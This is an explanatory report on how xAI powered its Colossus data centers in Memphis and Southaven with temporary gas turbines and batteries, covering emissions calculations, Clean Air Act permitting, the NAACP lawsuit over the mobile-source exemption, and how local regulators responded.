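| Small units, make unconfirmed | About 2.5 MW (reported) | At least 14 at Colossus 1, August 2024 | 60 |
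| Solar SMT-130 | About 16 MW | 4 at Colossus 1, August 2024; 12 by September 2025 | 10 |
| Solar Titan 350 | Just over 35 MW | 7 at Southaven, September 2025 | 5 |

The first fleet had at least 18 turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 megawatts. With the 50 megawatts due from the old substation, the total would be about 150 megawatts, the amount xAI had requested from the grid.

### Rented machines, with some to spare

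Most of the early turbines came from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that rents out power equipment. In September 2025, about 400 megawatts of its 600-megawatt fleet were serving xAI, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. A rental company that already owns or has ordered turbines can deliver them sooner than a manufacturer can fill a new order. Solaris told investors it was also leasing capacity from other owners for short periods to keep up with demand.

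The arrangement was only partly a rental. Another 900 megawatts were to go to a joint venture owned 50.1% by Solaris and 49.9% by xAI. The venture spent $112 million on equipment in the second quarter of 2025. Owning nearly half of the venture gives xAI more reason to keep using its turbines than if it could return them at the end of a rental.

An off-grid site also needs more turbines than its load alone would require. Turbines stop for maintenance and sometimes fail without warning, and hot weather reduces their output when the cooling equipment needs the most power. On a large grid, other power stations cover for one that fails, but an off-grid site has to keep its own spare capacity. If each turbine were out of service 5% of the time, at least one in a fleet of 27 would be down about three-quarters of the time.

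The turbines at Southaven could produce much more power than the clusters needed. In late 2025, the 27 turbines had a capacity of 495 megawatts, while the first cluster needed roughly 310, including cooling. By July 2026, the temporary fleet had a capacity of 1,775 megawatts, and Colossus 2 needed a little over 1,200. Some of that surplus was probably for expansion rather than to cover breakdowns.

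### Why training needs batteries

Training uses power unevenly. Thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time, then wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. It drops for longer when a fault stops the run. SemiAnalysis quotes a report from Meta's Llama developers that such moments can instantly change a data center's power use by tens of megawatts.

A 30-megawatt swing in demand is small for TVA, whose system demand reached 34,577 megawatts in January 2024, but it is a tenth of the total on an isolated 300-megawatt system. Generators have to match demand at every moment. When demand jumps, their shafts slow down and the frequency of the supply falls until the turbines burn more gas, which can take seconds. When demand drops, the shafts speed up and the frequency rises. If the frequency moves too far, protective equipment disconnects the generators and the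 site can lose power altogether.

One remedy is to keep the chips busy during the pauses. Engineers created a software setting, with "no_powerplant_blowup" in its name, that makes the GPUs run meaningless calculations. SemiAnalysis estimates that the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year at gigawatt scale.

xAI installed Tesla Megapacks instead. A Megapack is a large container of lithium-ion batteries with electronics that can switch between charging and discharging in a fraction of a second. When the chips pause, the batteries absorb the surplus, and when the chips resume, the batteries cover the shortfall. The turbines can then run at a nearly steady rate.

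Colossus 1 had 150 megawatts of Megapack batteries by May 2025, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). That figure is their maximum output, not how long they can sustain it. The batteries also helped xAI win its grid connection. TVA had asked the company to show it could cut its demand within 30 minutes of a request, and a site with batteries can do so without stopping all its chips.

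xAI went on to buy many more. Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (2025) gives the value of the batteries for Colossus 2 in its title, and Fortune (2026) describes rows of them going in beside the turbines. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center hub* counts 720 Megapacks in a satellite image from July 2026. Batteries on this scale can carry a site through a turbine failure, but they generate nothing, so the turbines still have to produce all the energy that the grid does not.

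### How selective catalytic reduction works

The flame in a turbine is hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into NOx. Selective catalytic reduction removes most of it from the exhaust. The equipment sprays in ammonia and passes the mixture over a catalyst, where the ammonia turns the NOx back into nitrogen, with water as the other product. For nitric oxide, the main component, the reaction is:

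4 NO + 4 NH₃ + O₂ → 4 N₂ + 6 H₂O

The catalyst works only within a certain temperature range. Exhaust from a simple turbine can be too hot, so some systems mix in cooler air first. The system also needs the right amount of ammonia, because too little leaves NOx in the exhaust and too much sends unused ammonia up the stack. Designers often aim to remove more than 90% of the NOx, according to a 2019 EPA manual that the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites.

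The county's permit for the 15 permanent turbines at Colossus 1, all SMT-130s, requires this equipment. At Southaven, only the 14 smallest of the 33 turbines on site in April 2026 had suitable controls for smog-forming pollutants, according to the NAACP's engineering expert. The expert also found water injection lines running to every turbine. Water injection is usually used to cool the flame so that less NOx forms, but it generally reduces NOx much less than a catalyst does.

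A catalyst system adds a large housing in the exhaust path, an ammonia tank, pumps and controls, which engineers have to size for the turbine and adjust once it is running. It also needs regular ammonia deliveries, because the reaction above uses more than half a ton of ammonia for each ton of nitric oxide removed.

There is no public figure for how much money or time this equipment would have taken, but a rough calculation suggests that the time mattered more to xAI. If the equipment added a tenth to the price of a 500-megawatt plant, it would have cost $250 million at SemiAnalysis's estimate of $5 billion per gigawatt. That is a little over two weeks of the site's revenue at Cleanview's rate. If waiting for the equipment delayed the opening by two months, the lost revenue would have been more than three times as much. The 14 controlled units at Southaven show that temporary turbines can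 be fitted with such equipment, at least in the smaller sizes.

### What "trailer-mounted" means

In July 2025 Mississippi's regulator accepted xAI's description of the turbines as mobile, because each would stay attached to a flatbed trailer. The NAACP disputes that this makes them legally mobile. An installed SMT-130 is 14 feet tall, almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, according to the manufacturer's specifications in the NAACP's filing. Another model at Southaven, the M35, weighs more than 400,000 pounds. The weight limit for a loaded truck on an interstate is normally 80,000 pounds.

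The NAACP's expert reports that the turbines stand on concrete pads and that some have exhaust stacks several stories high. Gas, water and electric lines run to each one. xAI had also installed 17 transformers and put up three structures that probably contain switching equipment. The expert thinks removing all this would take significant time.

The expert works for one side in the lawsuit, but anyone with access to the site could check the pads, stacks and transformers. These do not prove that the turbines cannot be moved. An attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center told Scientific American that dozens of temporary turbines disappeared from Colossus 1 at about the time similar machines began appearing in Mississippi. A turbine of this kind can be hauled away on a trailer, but while running it needs the same foundations and connections as a small power station.

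### What became of the bridge

The turbines were originally meant to supply power until the grid connection was ready. In May 2025 the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that xAI would remove some of the turbines at Colossus 1 over the next two months. About half would keep running until the second substation opened that fall, then serve only as backup.

Fifteen permanent turbines, with about 240 megawatts of capacity, replaced the temporary ones at Colossus 1. The computing equipment there can draw an estimated 340 megawatts, and in August 2026 the grid was supplying less than 160 megawatts to both Memphis campuses, so the site needed its turbines to run at full power, not just as a backup.

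At Southaven, xAI is replacing its temporary turbines with permanent ones. It has a permit for 41 permanent turbines with a total capacity of about 1,200 megawatts, and at least 27 were under construction in July 2026. Under the company's agreement with the state, removal of the temporary turbines could begin that August, and the last must be gone by July 2027, according to Benzinga's *SpaceXAI Agrees To Pull Temporary Turbines Near Memphis* (2026).

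Colossus 2 has since moved closer to a grid connection. On 20 August 2026 TVA's board approved a load of more than 100 megawatts for MZX Tech. The company will buy power directly from TVA, pay a new and higher rate for data centers, and build the necessary lines and transformers itself. In November Musk put the connection at almost a gigawatt, almost ten times the minimum the board approved. A day later The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported that the company and TVA were officially linked.

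Colossus 2 would probably still need the permanent turbines even with a full gigawatt from the grid. Musk described the gigawatt as additional power, and Epoch AI expects the computing equipment at Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 megawatts in February 2027, which would bring the whole facility's demand to about 2 gigawatts. The 41 permanent turbines and a one-gigawatt grid connection would together supply about 2.2 gigawatts.

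## When a gas turbine needs an air permit

xAI ran its temporary turbines at Southaven without an air permit because Mississippi's regulator had agreed, in a two-paragraph letter, that they did not need one. Besides the trailers, the letter relied on xAI's plan to keep each turbine on site for less than 12 months. A gas-fired power plant of that size normally needs a permit before construction starts. The legality of the Southaven plant therefore depends largely on whether a turbine on a trailer counts as a stationary source of pollution or a mobile one.

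### From national standards to a state permit

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets national limits on ozone, fine particulate matter, nitrogen dioxide and a few other pollutants in outdoor air. Each state then writes an implementation plan, a set of regulations for meeting those limits. The regulations must be at least as strict as the federal template. Once the EPA approves the plan, both the EPA and private citizens can sue to enforce it in federal court, which is how a dispute over a Mississippi regulation came before a federal judge.

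Mississippi's plan, as described in the NAACP's request for an injunction, requires a permit before anyone begins to build a new stationary source, large or small. It defines a stationary source as any "building, structure, facility, or installation" that emits or may emit regulated pollutants. Before operating the source, the owner must certify that it built what the permit describes. A permit granted later does not excuse having built without one, so the permit that xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech obtained in March 2026 doesn't settle the dispute. That permit also covers different turbines.

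A major source also needs a permit under New Source Review, the federal program for new and expanded sources of pollution. In areas that meet the national air standards, this is a Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) permit. DeSoto County counts as such an area for permitting. The American Lung Association gave it an F for ozone, but that grade is based on the association's own scale and has no legal effect.

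To get a PSD permit, the applicant has to model how its emissions will spread and show that they will not cause or contribute to a breach of the national standards. The operator must also monitor the plant's effect on air quality. The agency sets an emission limit based on the best available control technology, requiring the greatest reduction possible after taking into account cost, energy use and other environmental effects. Agencies usually start from the most effective control known and accept a weaker one only if the applicant shows that the better one is unworkable or too expensive. For NOx from gas turbines, the best available control is generally selective catalytic reduction, as in Shelby County's permit for Colossus 1. The agency also publishes a draft permit and takes comments from the public.

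All of this has to happen before construction because a finished plant is much harder to change. An agency can ask for a different layout or a catalyst housing during design. Once the turbines are running and a data center depends on them, every change interrupts operations.

The permit for the permanent turbines at Southaven took 201 days. MZX Tech applied on 22 August 2025, revised its application in January and received the permit on 11 March 2026. The exemption for the temporary turbines took four days. xAI wrote to MDEQ, the state regulator, on 25 July 2025, the agency replied on 29 July, and construction had begun by 1 August. If xAI had waited until March and then needed the same 11 weeks to connect the turbines, Colossus 2 would have opened at the end of May 2026, about seven months later than it did.

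### The 250-ton threshold at Southaven

For a plant like Southaven's, the threshold for a major source is 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant. Regulators compare this threshold with the plant's potential to emit, which is the most it could release in a year of running at full capacity around the clock. They have to use potential emissions because an unbuilt plant has no record of actual emissions.

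The NAACP's engineering expert put the potential NOx emissions of the first 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts, at 1,733 tons a year. That is almost seven times the threshold. The emission rate behind this figure is easy to work out:

495 MW × 8,760 hours = 4.34 million megawatt-hours

1,733 tons × 2,000 pounds = 3.47 million pounds of NOx

3.47 million pounds ÷ 4.34 million megawatt-hours = 0.8 pounds per megawatt-hour

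At 0.8 pounds per megawatt-hour, about 71 megawatts of turbines running all year would emit 250 tons. Five 16-megawatt turbines would be enough to make a plant a major source.

A catalyst system that removed 90% of the NOx from all 27 turbines would leave about 173 tons, which is below the threshold. The reduction counts only if it is legally enforceable, because an operator that had merely promised to use the system could save money on ammonia and replacement catalysts by switching it off. Without the catalysts, the turbines could run at full power for about 1,260 hours, or 53 days, before emitting 250 tons of NOx, but regulators would likewise count a limit on running time only if a permit or similar order imposed it. A company that cuts its emissions to stay below the threshold therefore still needs some kind of permit, but it avoids the longer PSD process.

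At Southaven, even an enforceable 90% cut in NOx would not have been enough, because the 27 turbines could also emit 588 tons of carbon monoxide a year, more than twice the threshold. Selective catalytic reduction, which cuts NOx, does not remove carbon monoxide, so the turbines would need a different catalyst for that.

The table compares the early temporary fleets with the permanent one. The figures for the temporary turbines come from the NAACP, and the figure for the permanent turbines comes from MZX Tech's own air modeling.

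| Turbines at Southaven | NOx, tons a year | Compared with the 250-ton threshold | NOx after a 90% cut | Carbon monoxide, tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 temporary (March 2026) | 1,733 | 6.9 times | 173 | 588 |
| 33 temporary (April 2026) | 2,508 | 10 times | 251 | 837 |
| 41 permanent, with controls | almost 425 | 1.7 times | already includes controls | not given |

The six turbines that xAI added between early March and mid-April account for 775 tons of potential NOx, so they alone would have exceeded the threshold. The fleet kept growing, and by the time the court ruled in October, the alleged total was more than 5,000 tons a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

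The plaintiffs' estimates come from their own expert and describe what the plant could emit, not what it did emit. But the 27 turbines' potential NOx emissions would fall below the 250-ton threshold only if the expert had overestimated them by a factor of seven. Even at the roughly 310 megawatts that the first cluster needed, a year of running at the average emission rate would produce almost 1,100 tons of NOx, more than four times the threshold.

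The permanent turbines best show what a permit changes. If they ran all year, they would emit 425 tons of NOx from about 1,200 megawatts of capacity. That is about 0.08 pounds per megawatt-hour, a tenth of the rate for the temporary fleet. MZX Tech's modeling also showed effects on air quality above the "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers from the stacks. Exceeding these screening levels does not break the law, but the agency then has to look more closely. The temporary turbines started up without any such review, although the first 27 could emit four times as much NOx as the permanent ones.

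### The argument for an exemption

xAI does not need to show that the turbines were clean or small. If they are mobile sources, New Source Review does not apply to them, however much they emit.

Mississippi's plan exempts "mobile" sources from its permit requirement but does not define the word. In its June 2026 motion to dismiss the case, xAI argued that the exemption covers its turbines, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026). The company also stressed that the Clean Air Act gives states "primary responsibility" for meeting federal air standards, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). On this view, MDEQ was interpreting a term in a regulation it routinely administers. xAI had asked the agency and received a written answer before it started to build.

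Federal law gives this reading some support. The Clean Air Act excludes emissions from nonroad engines from its definition of a stationary source, so these engines need no New Source Review permit. Nonroad engines include portable or transportable ones, and the federal definition lists a trailer as one sign that an engine is transportable. An engine loses this status if it stays in one place for more than 12 months. MDEQ's two reasons, the trailer and the 12 months, closely match these tests. In Memphis, the Shelby County Health Department had already treated the first turbines at Colossus 1 as nonroad engines.

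Such an exemption is also practical. A hospital that loses power in a storm, or a contractor working where there is no grid connection, may need a generator for a few weeks, and it would make little sense to require a permit that can take half a year to get.

At least one legal commentator found xAI's position convincing. *Why xAI is Likely to Prevail in NAACP Data Center Lawsuit* (Green Building Law Update, 2026), published soon after the suit began, described the case as a conflict between fast-changing infrastructure and an older system of regulation.

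### Why the trailer does not settle it

Mississippi's plan does not define "mobile", so in its reply the NAACP looks to the EPA's regulations, which define a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. The turbines are not vehicles, because they neither propel themselves nor carry anything, so they can be mobile sources only if they are nonroad engines.

The federal definition of a nonroad engine excludes any engine subject to the performance standards in section 111 of the Clean Air Act. Under section 111, the EPA sets emission standards for categories of new equipment, and these apply directly across the country. The EPA has had standards for gas turbines since the 1970s. They cover turbines that can burn more than about 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour. An SMT-130 at full power burns about 154 million, or 15 times the cutoff. A turbine of similar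 efficiency would reach the cutoff at about one megawatt, so even the smallest units reported in Memphis, at 2.5 megawatts, would be well above it.

The section 111 standards apply only to stationary turbines, and whether these turbines are stationary is the question in dispute. The argument is not circular, though, because the standards define "stationary" without relying on the definition of a nonroad engine. A turbine is stationary if it is neither self-propelled nor "intended to be propelled while performing its function", even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". A turbine that generates power while parked on a trailer meets this definition, so it is subject to section 111 and cannot be a nonroad engine, even if it leaves within 12 months.

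The rules for piston engines are different, which may explain some of the confusion. The EPA's standards for stationary diesel engines exclude nonroad engines, so the first question is whether an engine is nonroad. A diesel generator on a trailer can qualify as nonroad and avoid the permit. Patrick Anderson of the Southern Environmental Law Center, which, with Earthjustice, represents the NAACP, told DeSoto County News that the exception usually covers much smaller machines, such as "a backup diesel engine or something you might tow behind a car". Regulators used to portable diesel generators may have applied the same test to turbines, though MDEQ's letter cites no legal authority that would confirm this.

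The legal argument doesn't depend on the turbines' size, which Anderson's comparison conveys vividly. Section 111 would also apply to a five-megawatt turbine that fits easily on one trailer.

MDEQ's other reason, that the turbines were temporary, has less support in the law. The NAACP argues that the Clean Air Act contains no general exemption for temporary major sources. Mississippi's plan provides a permit for facilities that will be at a site only temporarily, and the state's Permit Board may issue one that is valid statewide or in several areas. That provision would have little purpose if temporary facilities needed no permit.

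The federal definition of a nonroad engine counts a replacement engine's time together with that of the engine it replaced, if both do the same job. Otherwise, a company could also evade the 12-month limit by replacing every turbine after 11 months, and run the plant for years. The NAACP similarly objects to "perpetual exemptions on an installment plan".

xAI has a better argument in the wording of the PSD rules. They forbid a company to "begin actual construction" without a permit, and define this as on-site work on an emissions unit that is "of a permanent nature". xAI could argue that installing a turbine it intends to remove within a year is not permanent work. The NAACP answers that the definition specifically includes foundations and underground pipework, and points to the concrete pads and supply lines at Southaven. The dispute on this point is partly about facts, such as what xAI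 built for the temporary turbines and what it meant to keep for the permanent ones.

It is unclear how much weight the state's letter should carry. The Clean Air Act imposes strict liability, so a company can violate it without meaning to. The NAACP cites a 2002 federal appeals court decision that allowed a citizen suit even though a state agency had decided that no permit was necessary. That case concerned the Clean Water Act, so it is not a direct precedent, but its reasoning applies well here. If a state agency's letter could block a citizen suit, any state could waive the federal minimum for a company it wanted to attract.

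### What the EPA's January 2026 rule changed

On 15 January 2026, when xAI already had 27 turbines at Southaven, the EPA (2026) published new emission standards for gas turbines under section 111 of the Clean Air Act. The rule leaves permits to a different part of the Act. Some press accounts reported that it closed the loophole xAI had used, and others that it opened a new one, but neither version is quite right. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* gives the first version in a photo caption, which states that the EPA "ruled such turbines require permits before they can run".

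The accounts that say the rule closed a loophole rely on a passage in which the EPA wrote that it has historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources, not as nonroad engines. The passage helps the NAACP because it confirms the EPA's existing position, but for the same reason it did not create a new obligation. If the NAACP is right, the Southaven turbines already needed permits in August 2025, five months before the rule came out.

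The accounts of a new loophole refer to a subcategory that the EPA created for turbines in temporary use. Being in that subcategory can change which emission standard applies to a turbine, but it does not remove the need for a permit. The subcategory also weakens xAI's argument, because the EPA placed it within the category of *stationary* combustion turbines. That would make no sense if a turbine stopped being stationary whenever its owner planned to move it.

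The national standards are fairly lenient. For most new turbines, the EPA based the NOx limit on combustion controls, which reduce the amount of NOx that forms in the flame. It used selective catalytic reduction as the basis for only one subcategory. A turbine without a catalyst can meet the national standard and still need a catalyst under a PSD permit, because the standard is only a minimum and the permitting agency has to decide what the best available technology is for each plant.

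The new standards apply to turbines whose construction began after 13 December 2024. Older turbines, which may include some of xAI's rented machines, remain under earlier standards. A turbine's age makes no difference to the exemption, because both sets of standards come under section 111 and being subject to either set excludes a turbine from the nonroad category.

The rule also exempts turbines from the section 111 standards if they become subject to EPA nonroad standards. This exclusion had no effect in January 2026 because the EPA had no nonroad standards for turbines. But the NAACP's main argument is that section 111 prevents the turbines from being nonroad engines. If the EPA adopted nonroad standards for portable turbines, that argument would no longer apply to them, and a turbine on a trailer might then avoid New Source Review. The January rule left the permit requirement unchanged,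 but it gave the EPA a way to remove it later for some turbines without new legislation.

The EPA had also considered clarifying its definition of a stationary combustion turbine but decided against it. Under the existing wording, a turbine mounted on a vehicle could therefore still count as stationary at the time of the ruling in the Southaven case.

### The mobile-source ruling of October 2026

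Judge Debra Brown rejected the exemption on 30 October 2026, when she refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit. She held that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources' under Mississippi's SIP" (state implementation plan), in a sentence that CNBC published and Bot Mutiny reproduced.

*xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) describes the judge's reasoning. xAI argued that it had relied on MDEQ's view. The judge accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" the company of its position, but found that the court was not bound by it. She instead applied the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts and concluded that the plant is not a mobile source under those rules. The NAACP had proposed essentially the same approach, using federal law to define a word that the state had left undefined.

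The ruling makes letters like MDEQ's much less useful to developers. A state agency can decide not to enforce a permit requirement, but its letter may not protect a company from a federal lawsuit. The ruling's wider effect is limited for now, because a federal district court's decision does not bind other courts. A judge in Tennessee could rule differently on similar turbines in Memphis, and the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Mississippi, could overturn Brown's decision.

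The judge has not found that xAI violated the Clean Air Act. At this stage, a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The NAACP still has to prove those claims, including its emission figures. xAI can contest them and can also argue that it had not begun "actual construction" as the PSD rules define it. Green Building Law Update's prediction was wrong about the mobile-source question, but xAI could still win on other grounds.

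MDEQ's letter could also matter if the court finds a violation and sets a penalty. The Clean Air Act requires courts to consider a company's good-faith efforts to comply, and xAI can point out that it asked the regulator before it built. Courts must also consider how much the company gained by not complying, which would include the value of opening the Colossus 2 cluster months earlier.

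## Memphis, 2024 to 2025: how local regulators handled the first turbines

Shelby County exempted xAI's temporary turbines a year before Mississippi did. Its health department adopted the exemption informally in the summer of 2024, when Colossus 1 was starting up, but did not explain it in writing until 2 July 2025, the day it approved 15 permanent turbines for the site. In between, the department received a detailed legal complaint, and aerial images showed heat from more than 30 turbines. The department did not fine xAI or order the company to turn anything off.

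### Who knew about the project in June 2024

The Greater Memphis Chamber, a privately funded business association, announced the project on 5 June 2024. Talks had been under way since at least 3 March, when xAI was already asking to be running by 1 June, a chamber official told WREG. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, the city council member for the district, first heard of the project on the evening news, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024). Other council members found out that day or the night before. Mayor Paul Young and the utilities already knew, and MLGW officials had signed nondisclosure agreements. Even at the press conference, the chamber's president would not say where the site was, citing "global security concerns".

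The project could stay secret because it needed no vote. ProPublica and the Memphis newsroom MLK50 reported that xAI did not ask for tax incentives, which would have brought a public review, and that the factory already had industrial zoning. Environmental groups objected that the power deal had also bypassed the city council and the board of the utility, MLGW, according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Say xAI Deal Sidestepped MLGW Board, Memphis City Council*. MLGW describes its electricity contracts with xAI as standard service agreements, which may be why there was no vote.

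After the announcement, MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, briefed the council on how much power and water xAI would use and said the company would pay for its own water connection. Neither WREG's account of the meeting nor the fact sheet MLGW later published mentions turbines, although the fact sheet describes the gas supply. But 16 turbines were on the site by 12 June, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned digest of the case documents that draws on satellite images from the Southern Environmental Law Center. Many residents learned about the turbines from a press release by the law center, according to Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk’s Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits*.

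Bobby White, the chamber's chief government affairs officer, defended the silence. "Confidentiality is a hallmark of economic development," he told Inside Climate News, adding that companies need not let residents "check off" each step of a project built without public money. His argument fairly describes how cities compete for factories, but it is a weaker defense of the turbines because the air permit process gives the public notice and a chance to comment no matter who pays.

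### The August letter

On 19 July 2024 the law center asked the county for its records on the site. On 1 August, seven weeks after the first satellite image of the turbines, the county's attorney replied that the agency responsible for permitting them had no permit applications and no notes of any meeting about xAI.

Hardiman (2024) reported in *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* on 10 August that the health department had confirmed there was no permit. An unnamed source close to xAI said the company could run the turbines "by right for 364 days". The law center could not find out who had granted this right.

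The Southern Environmental Law Center wrote to the Shelby County Health Department on 26 August 2024 on behalf of Memphis Community Against Pollution and three other local groups. The center counted at least 18 turbines, totaling about 100 megawatts, and three more that did not seem to be running yet. It estimated that the 18 could emit 130 tons of NOx a year, which would make them the county's ninth-largest source. The groups argued that the turbines were too powerful to qualify as nonroad engines, no matter how short their time on the site.

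They also pointed out that under the county's air code, the health officer "shall issue a notice to correct the violation" on receiving evidence of one, and may order a shutdown if the operator does not comply. As a precedent, they cited the department's December 2021 order that another business, Planter's Gin Company, stop operating because it had no permit. The groups sent copies to air officials at the EPA and the state, so county, state and federal regulators had all received the argument within three months of the turbines' arrival.

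The letter's estimate of the plant's size was probably too low. It included 2.5 megawatts for each of the 14 smaller turbines, a figure from an X user's reading of satellite images. The law center later identified them as 5.2-megawatt Caterpillar units, which would bring the total to nearly 140 megawatts. Even so, 130 tons of NOx is well below the major-source threshold, so in August 2024 the groups asked the county to require only an ordinary permit.

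The department told NPR in September that it regulates gas-burning generators only if they stay in one place for more than 364 days. It said it had no "current permitting authority" over the turbines and that they were the EPA's responsibility. The EPA said it had issued no permits and was "looking into the matter". The number of turbines roughly doubled while each agency referred the issue to the other.

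### Fifteen turbines or 33

xAI applied for its first air permit in January 2025, for 15 permanent turbines. By then it had many more on the site. Lynn, a consultant for the company, told a webinar that the 35 turbines already there needed no permit because temporary sources could stay for 364 days. In the account quoted by Willison, xAI planned to add selective catalytic reduction, which would lower NOx in the exhaust from 9 parts per million to 2, only after the county approved the permit.

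The dispute that spring was about how many of the 35 turbines were running. According to HackSignal's *Environmental Group Exposes xAI's Hidden Pollution*, Mayor Young said xAI had told him that 15 were running and that the company was only storing the others. In April the law center released aerial thermal images showing 33 turbines giving off heat. KeShaun Pearson of Memphis Community Against Pollution took the finding to the county commissioners the same day, according to Kerr's *Elon Musk’s xAI powering its facility in Memphis with ‘illegal’ generators* (2025).

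A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which every surface gives off and which increases steeply with temperature. The exhaust of a running gas turbine is typically around 500°C and heats the stack it passes through. A turbine in storage stays close to the temperature of the air. Total radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the difference is large. For a stack surface at 300°C (573 kelvin), compared with one at 20°C (293 kelvin):

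(573 ÷ 293)⁴ ≈ 15

The hot stack radiates about 15 times as much and stands out as a bright spot, while an idle unit blends into its surroundings.

The thermal images don't prove that xAI ran 33 turbines at full power all year, because a turbine can stay warm for hours after it stops and a single flight can't show how hard or how often each one runs. But if xAI was storing 20 turbines, at least 18 of those were hot, which is hard to explain. Public records also supported the method at Southaven. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* found 15 of the 27 turbines there running in thermal footage from January 2026, and the records showed that xAI had used 18 of the 27 since November.

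White was still giving the figure of 15 in July 2025. xAI had removed some turbines by then, but the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) reported at least 24 on the site in a satellite image from 1 July.

### What the city hoped to gain

Supporters saw the project as a rare chance for a shrinking city. The chamber put xAI's investment at $12 billion and expected about 500 well-paid jobs. It forecast tens of millions of dollars in city and county property taxes in the first year and as much as $100 million in the second. Young planned to give 25% of the tax revenue from Colossus 1 to the neighborhoods nearest the site. xAI agreed to pay for repairs and new athletic fields at four local schools.

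Electrolux, the building's previous owner, received a $97 million state grant for the factory and a 15-year local tax abatement of 75%. The abatement had no provision for recovering the money if Electrolux left, as it later did. xAI agreed to pay its full property taxes, though MLGW was to reimburse about $24 million of the cost of the new substation for its grid connection through a monthly allowance.

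Tax revenue is a stronger argument for the project than jobs. By the chamber's figures, xAI would invest $24 million for each job it created. MLGW's job estimate was lower than the chamber's, at more than 300, and in July 2025 xAI was advertising only 21 openings in Memphis.

The largest environmental promise was an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater for cooling. Memphis takes its drinking water from an aquifer, and the Greater Memphis Chamber said the plant would save 4.745 billion gallons of it a year. That figure equals the plant's full planned output, 13 million gallons a day, for all 365 days. xAI expected to use about 5 million gallons a day, and the rest could go to TVA's Allen power station and the nearby steel mill. Unlike other parts of the project, the plant did come before the city council. Hardiman's *Memphis City Council gives final approval to xAI land deal* reported that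 the council approved the sale of land for it. xAI broke ground in August 2025, but Musk later put the plant on hold until Colossus 2 was complete, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*. Young and McGowen responded with public letters urging the company to finish it.

The chamber also tried to reassure residents about oversight by sending nearby households a mailer in June 2025. It carried the logos of nine agencies that the chamber said had "regulatory oversight and authority" over the site. ProPublica found that only the EPA and the county health department clearly oversaw the site's effects on air quality and health. MLGW and the state environment department said they had no authority over the facility. White admitted to using the word "regulatory" loosely.

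His better argument to the activists was that anyone who wanted companies to behave differently should change the policy that allowed their behavior. This assumed that the policy did allow it, which was the point in dispute. One resident remembered him also warning at a church meeting that Memphis could not afford to lose companies to Mississippi, where xAI nonetheless put its next power plant.

### The permit of 2 July 2025

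The public got its first formal chance to comment on the turbines at a hearing in April 2025, ten months after they arrived. Brent Mayo, an xAI executive, read a statement and left before residents spoke. *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit* (Hardiman, 2025) reports that the county received more than 1,000 written comments, while Inside Climate News reports more than 2,000. Most opposed the turbines. The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America (2025) was among those asking the county to refuse the permit.

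Opposition alone could not decide the permit application. Michelle Taylor, then the county's health director, explained that a permit means only that the application "meets the legal requirement to pollute the environment", not that the project is healthy or in the public interest (quoted in Dries, *Officials seeks public comment on xAI air permit*).

The department granted the permit on 2 July to CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate. The permit covers 15 SMT-130 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts, according to Particle News, and requires selective catalytic reduction. xAI must report twice a year, keep five years of monitoring records and limit how often it starts and stops the turbines. The permit expires on 2 January 2027, according to Hoodline's *Memphis Health Department Approves xAI's Gas Turbine Project Amid Environmental Concerns* (2025).

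The turbines' potential NOx emissions are 87.14 tons a year, about a third of the threshold for a major source. That is only because of the catalysts. At the 9 parts per million that xAI's consultant gave for exhaust without them, the same turbines could emit:

87.14 tons × (9 ÷ 2) = 392 tons a year

This would have made the plant a major source. The law center estimated that the temporary fleet, at its peak of about 420 megawatts, had the potential to emit far more, between 1,000 and 2,100 tons a year. That is roughly 7 to 14 times as much per megawatt as the permitted turbines.

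The chamber described the 15 turbines as secondary backup power, but the permit does not limit them to that use. If all 15 run at full power around the clock, 87 tons works out to 0.08 pounds per megawatt-hour, about the same rate as for the permanent turbines at Southaven, so the county evidently assessed the plant for continuous use. Floodlight's thermal footage showed some of the turbines running in late January 2026.

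The department imposed no penalty in the 13 months before the permit. Its technical manager, who had received a copy of the August 2024 letter, eventually told the law center in writing that temporary turbines of any size were nonroad engines and had never needed a permit.

Whether the temporary turbines counted also determined what kind of permit xAI needed. If they did not, the 15 permanent turbines were a new minor source. If they did, xAI was expanding an existing major source and might have needed the full federal review, including a requirement to use the best available control technology. According to the law center, at least 22 turbines were running when the county issued the permit, and the permit did not cover 11 of them. Those 11 alone could emit at least 560 tons of NOx a year, more than twice the major-source threshold. The other 11 were apparently among the 15 that the permit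 allowed xAI to build.

Turbines were on the site by 12 June 2024, so the department's 364-day limit for any that had stayed in place ran out on 11 June 2025, three weeks before the department issued the permit. Satellite images from 1 July show turbines of some of the same models still there. It is unclear from the images whether these were the same machines, but under the federal definition a replacement doing the same job does not restart the time limit.

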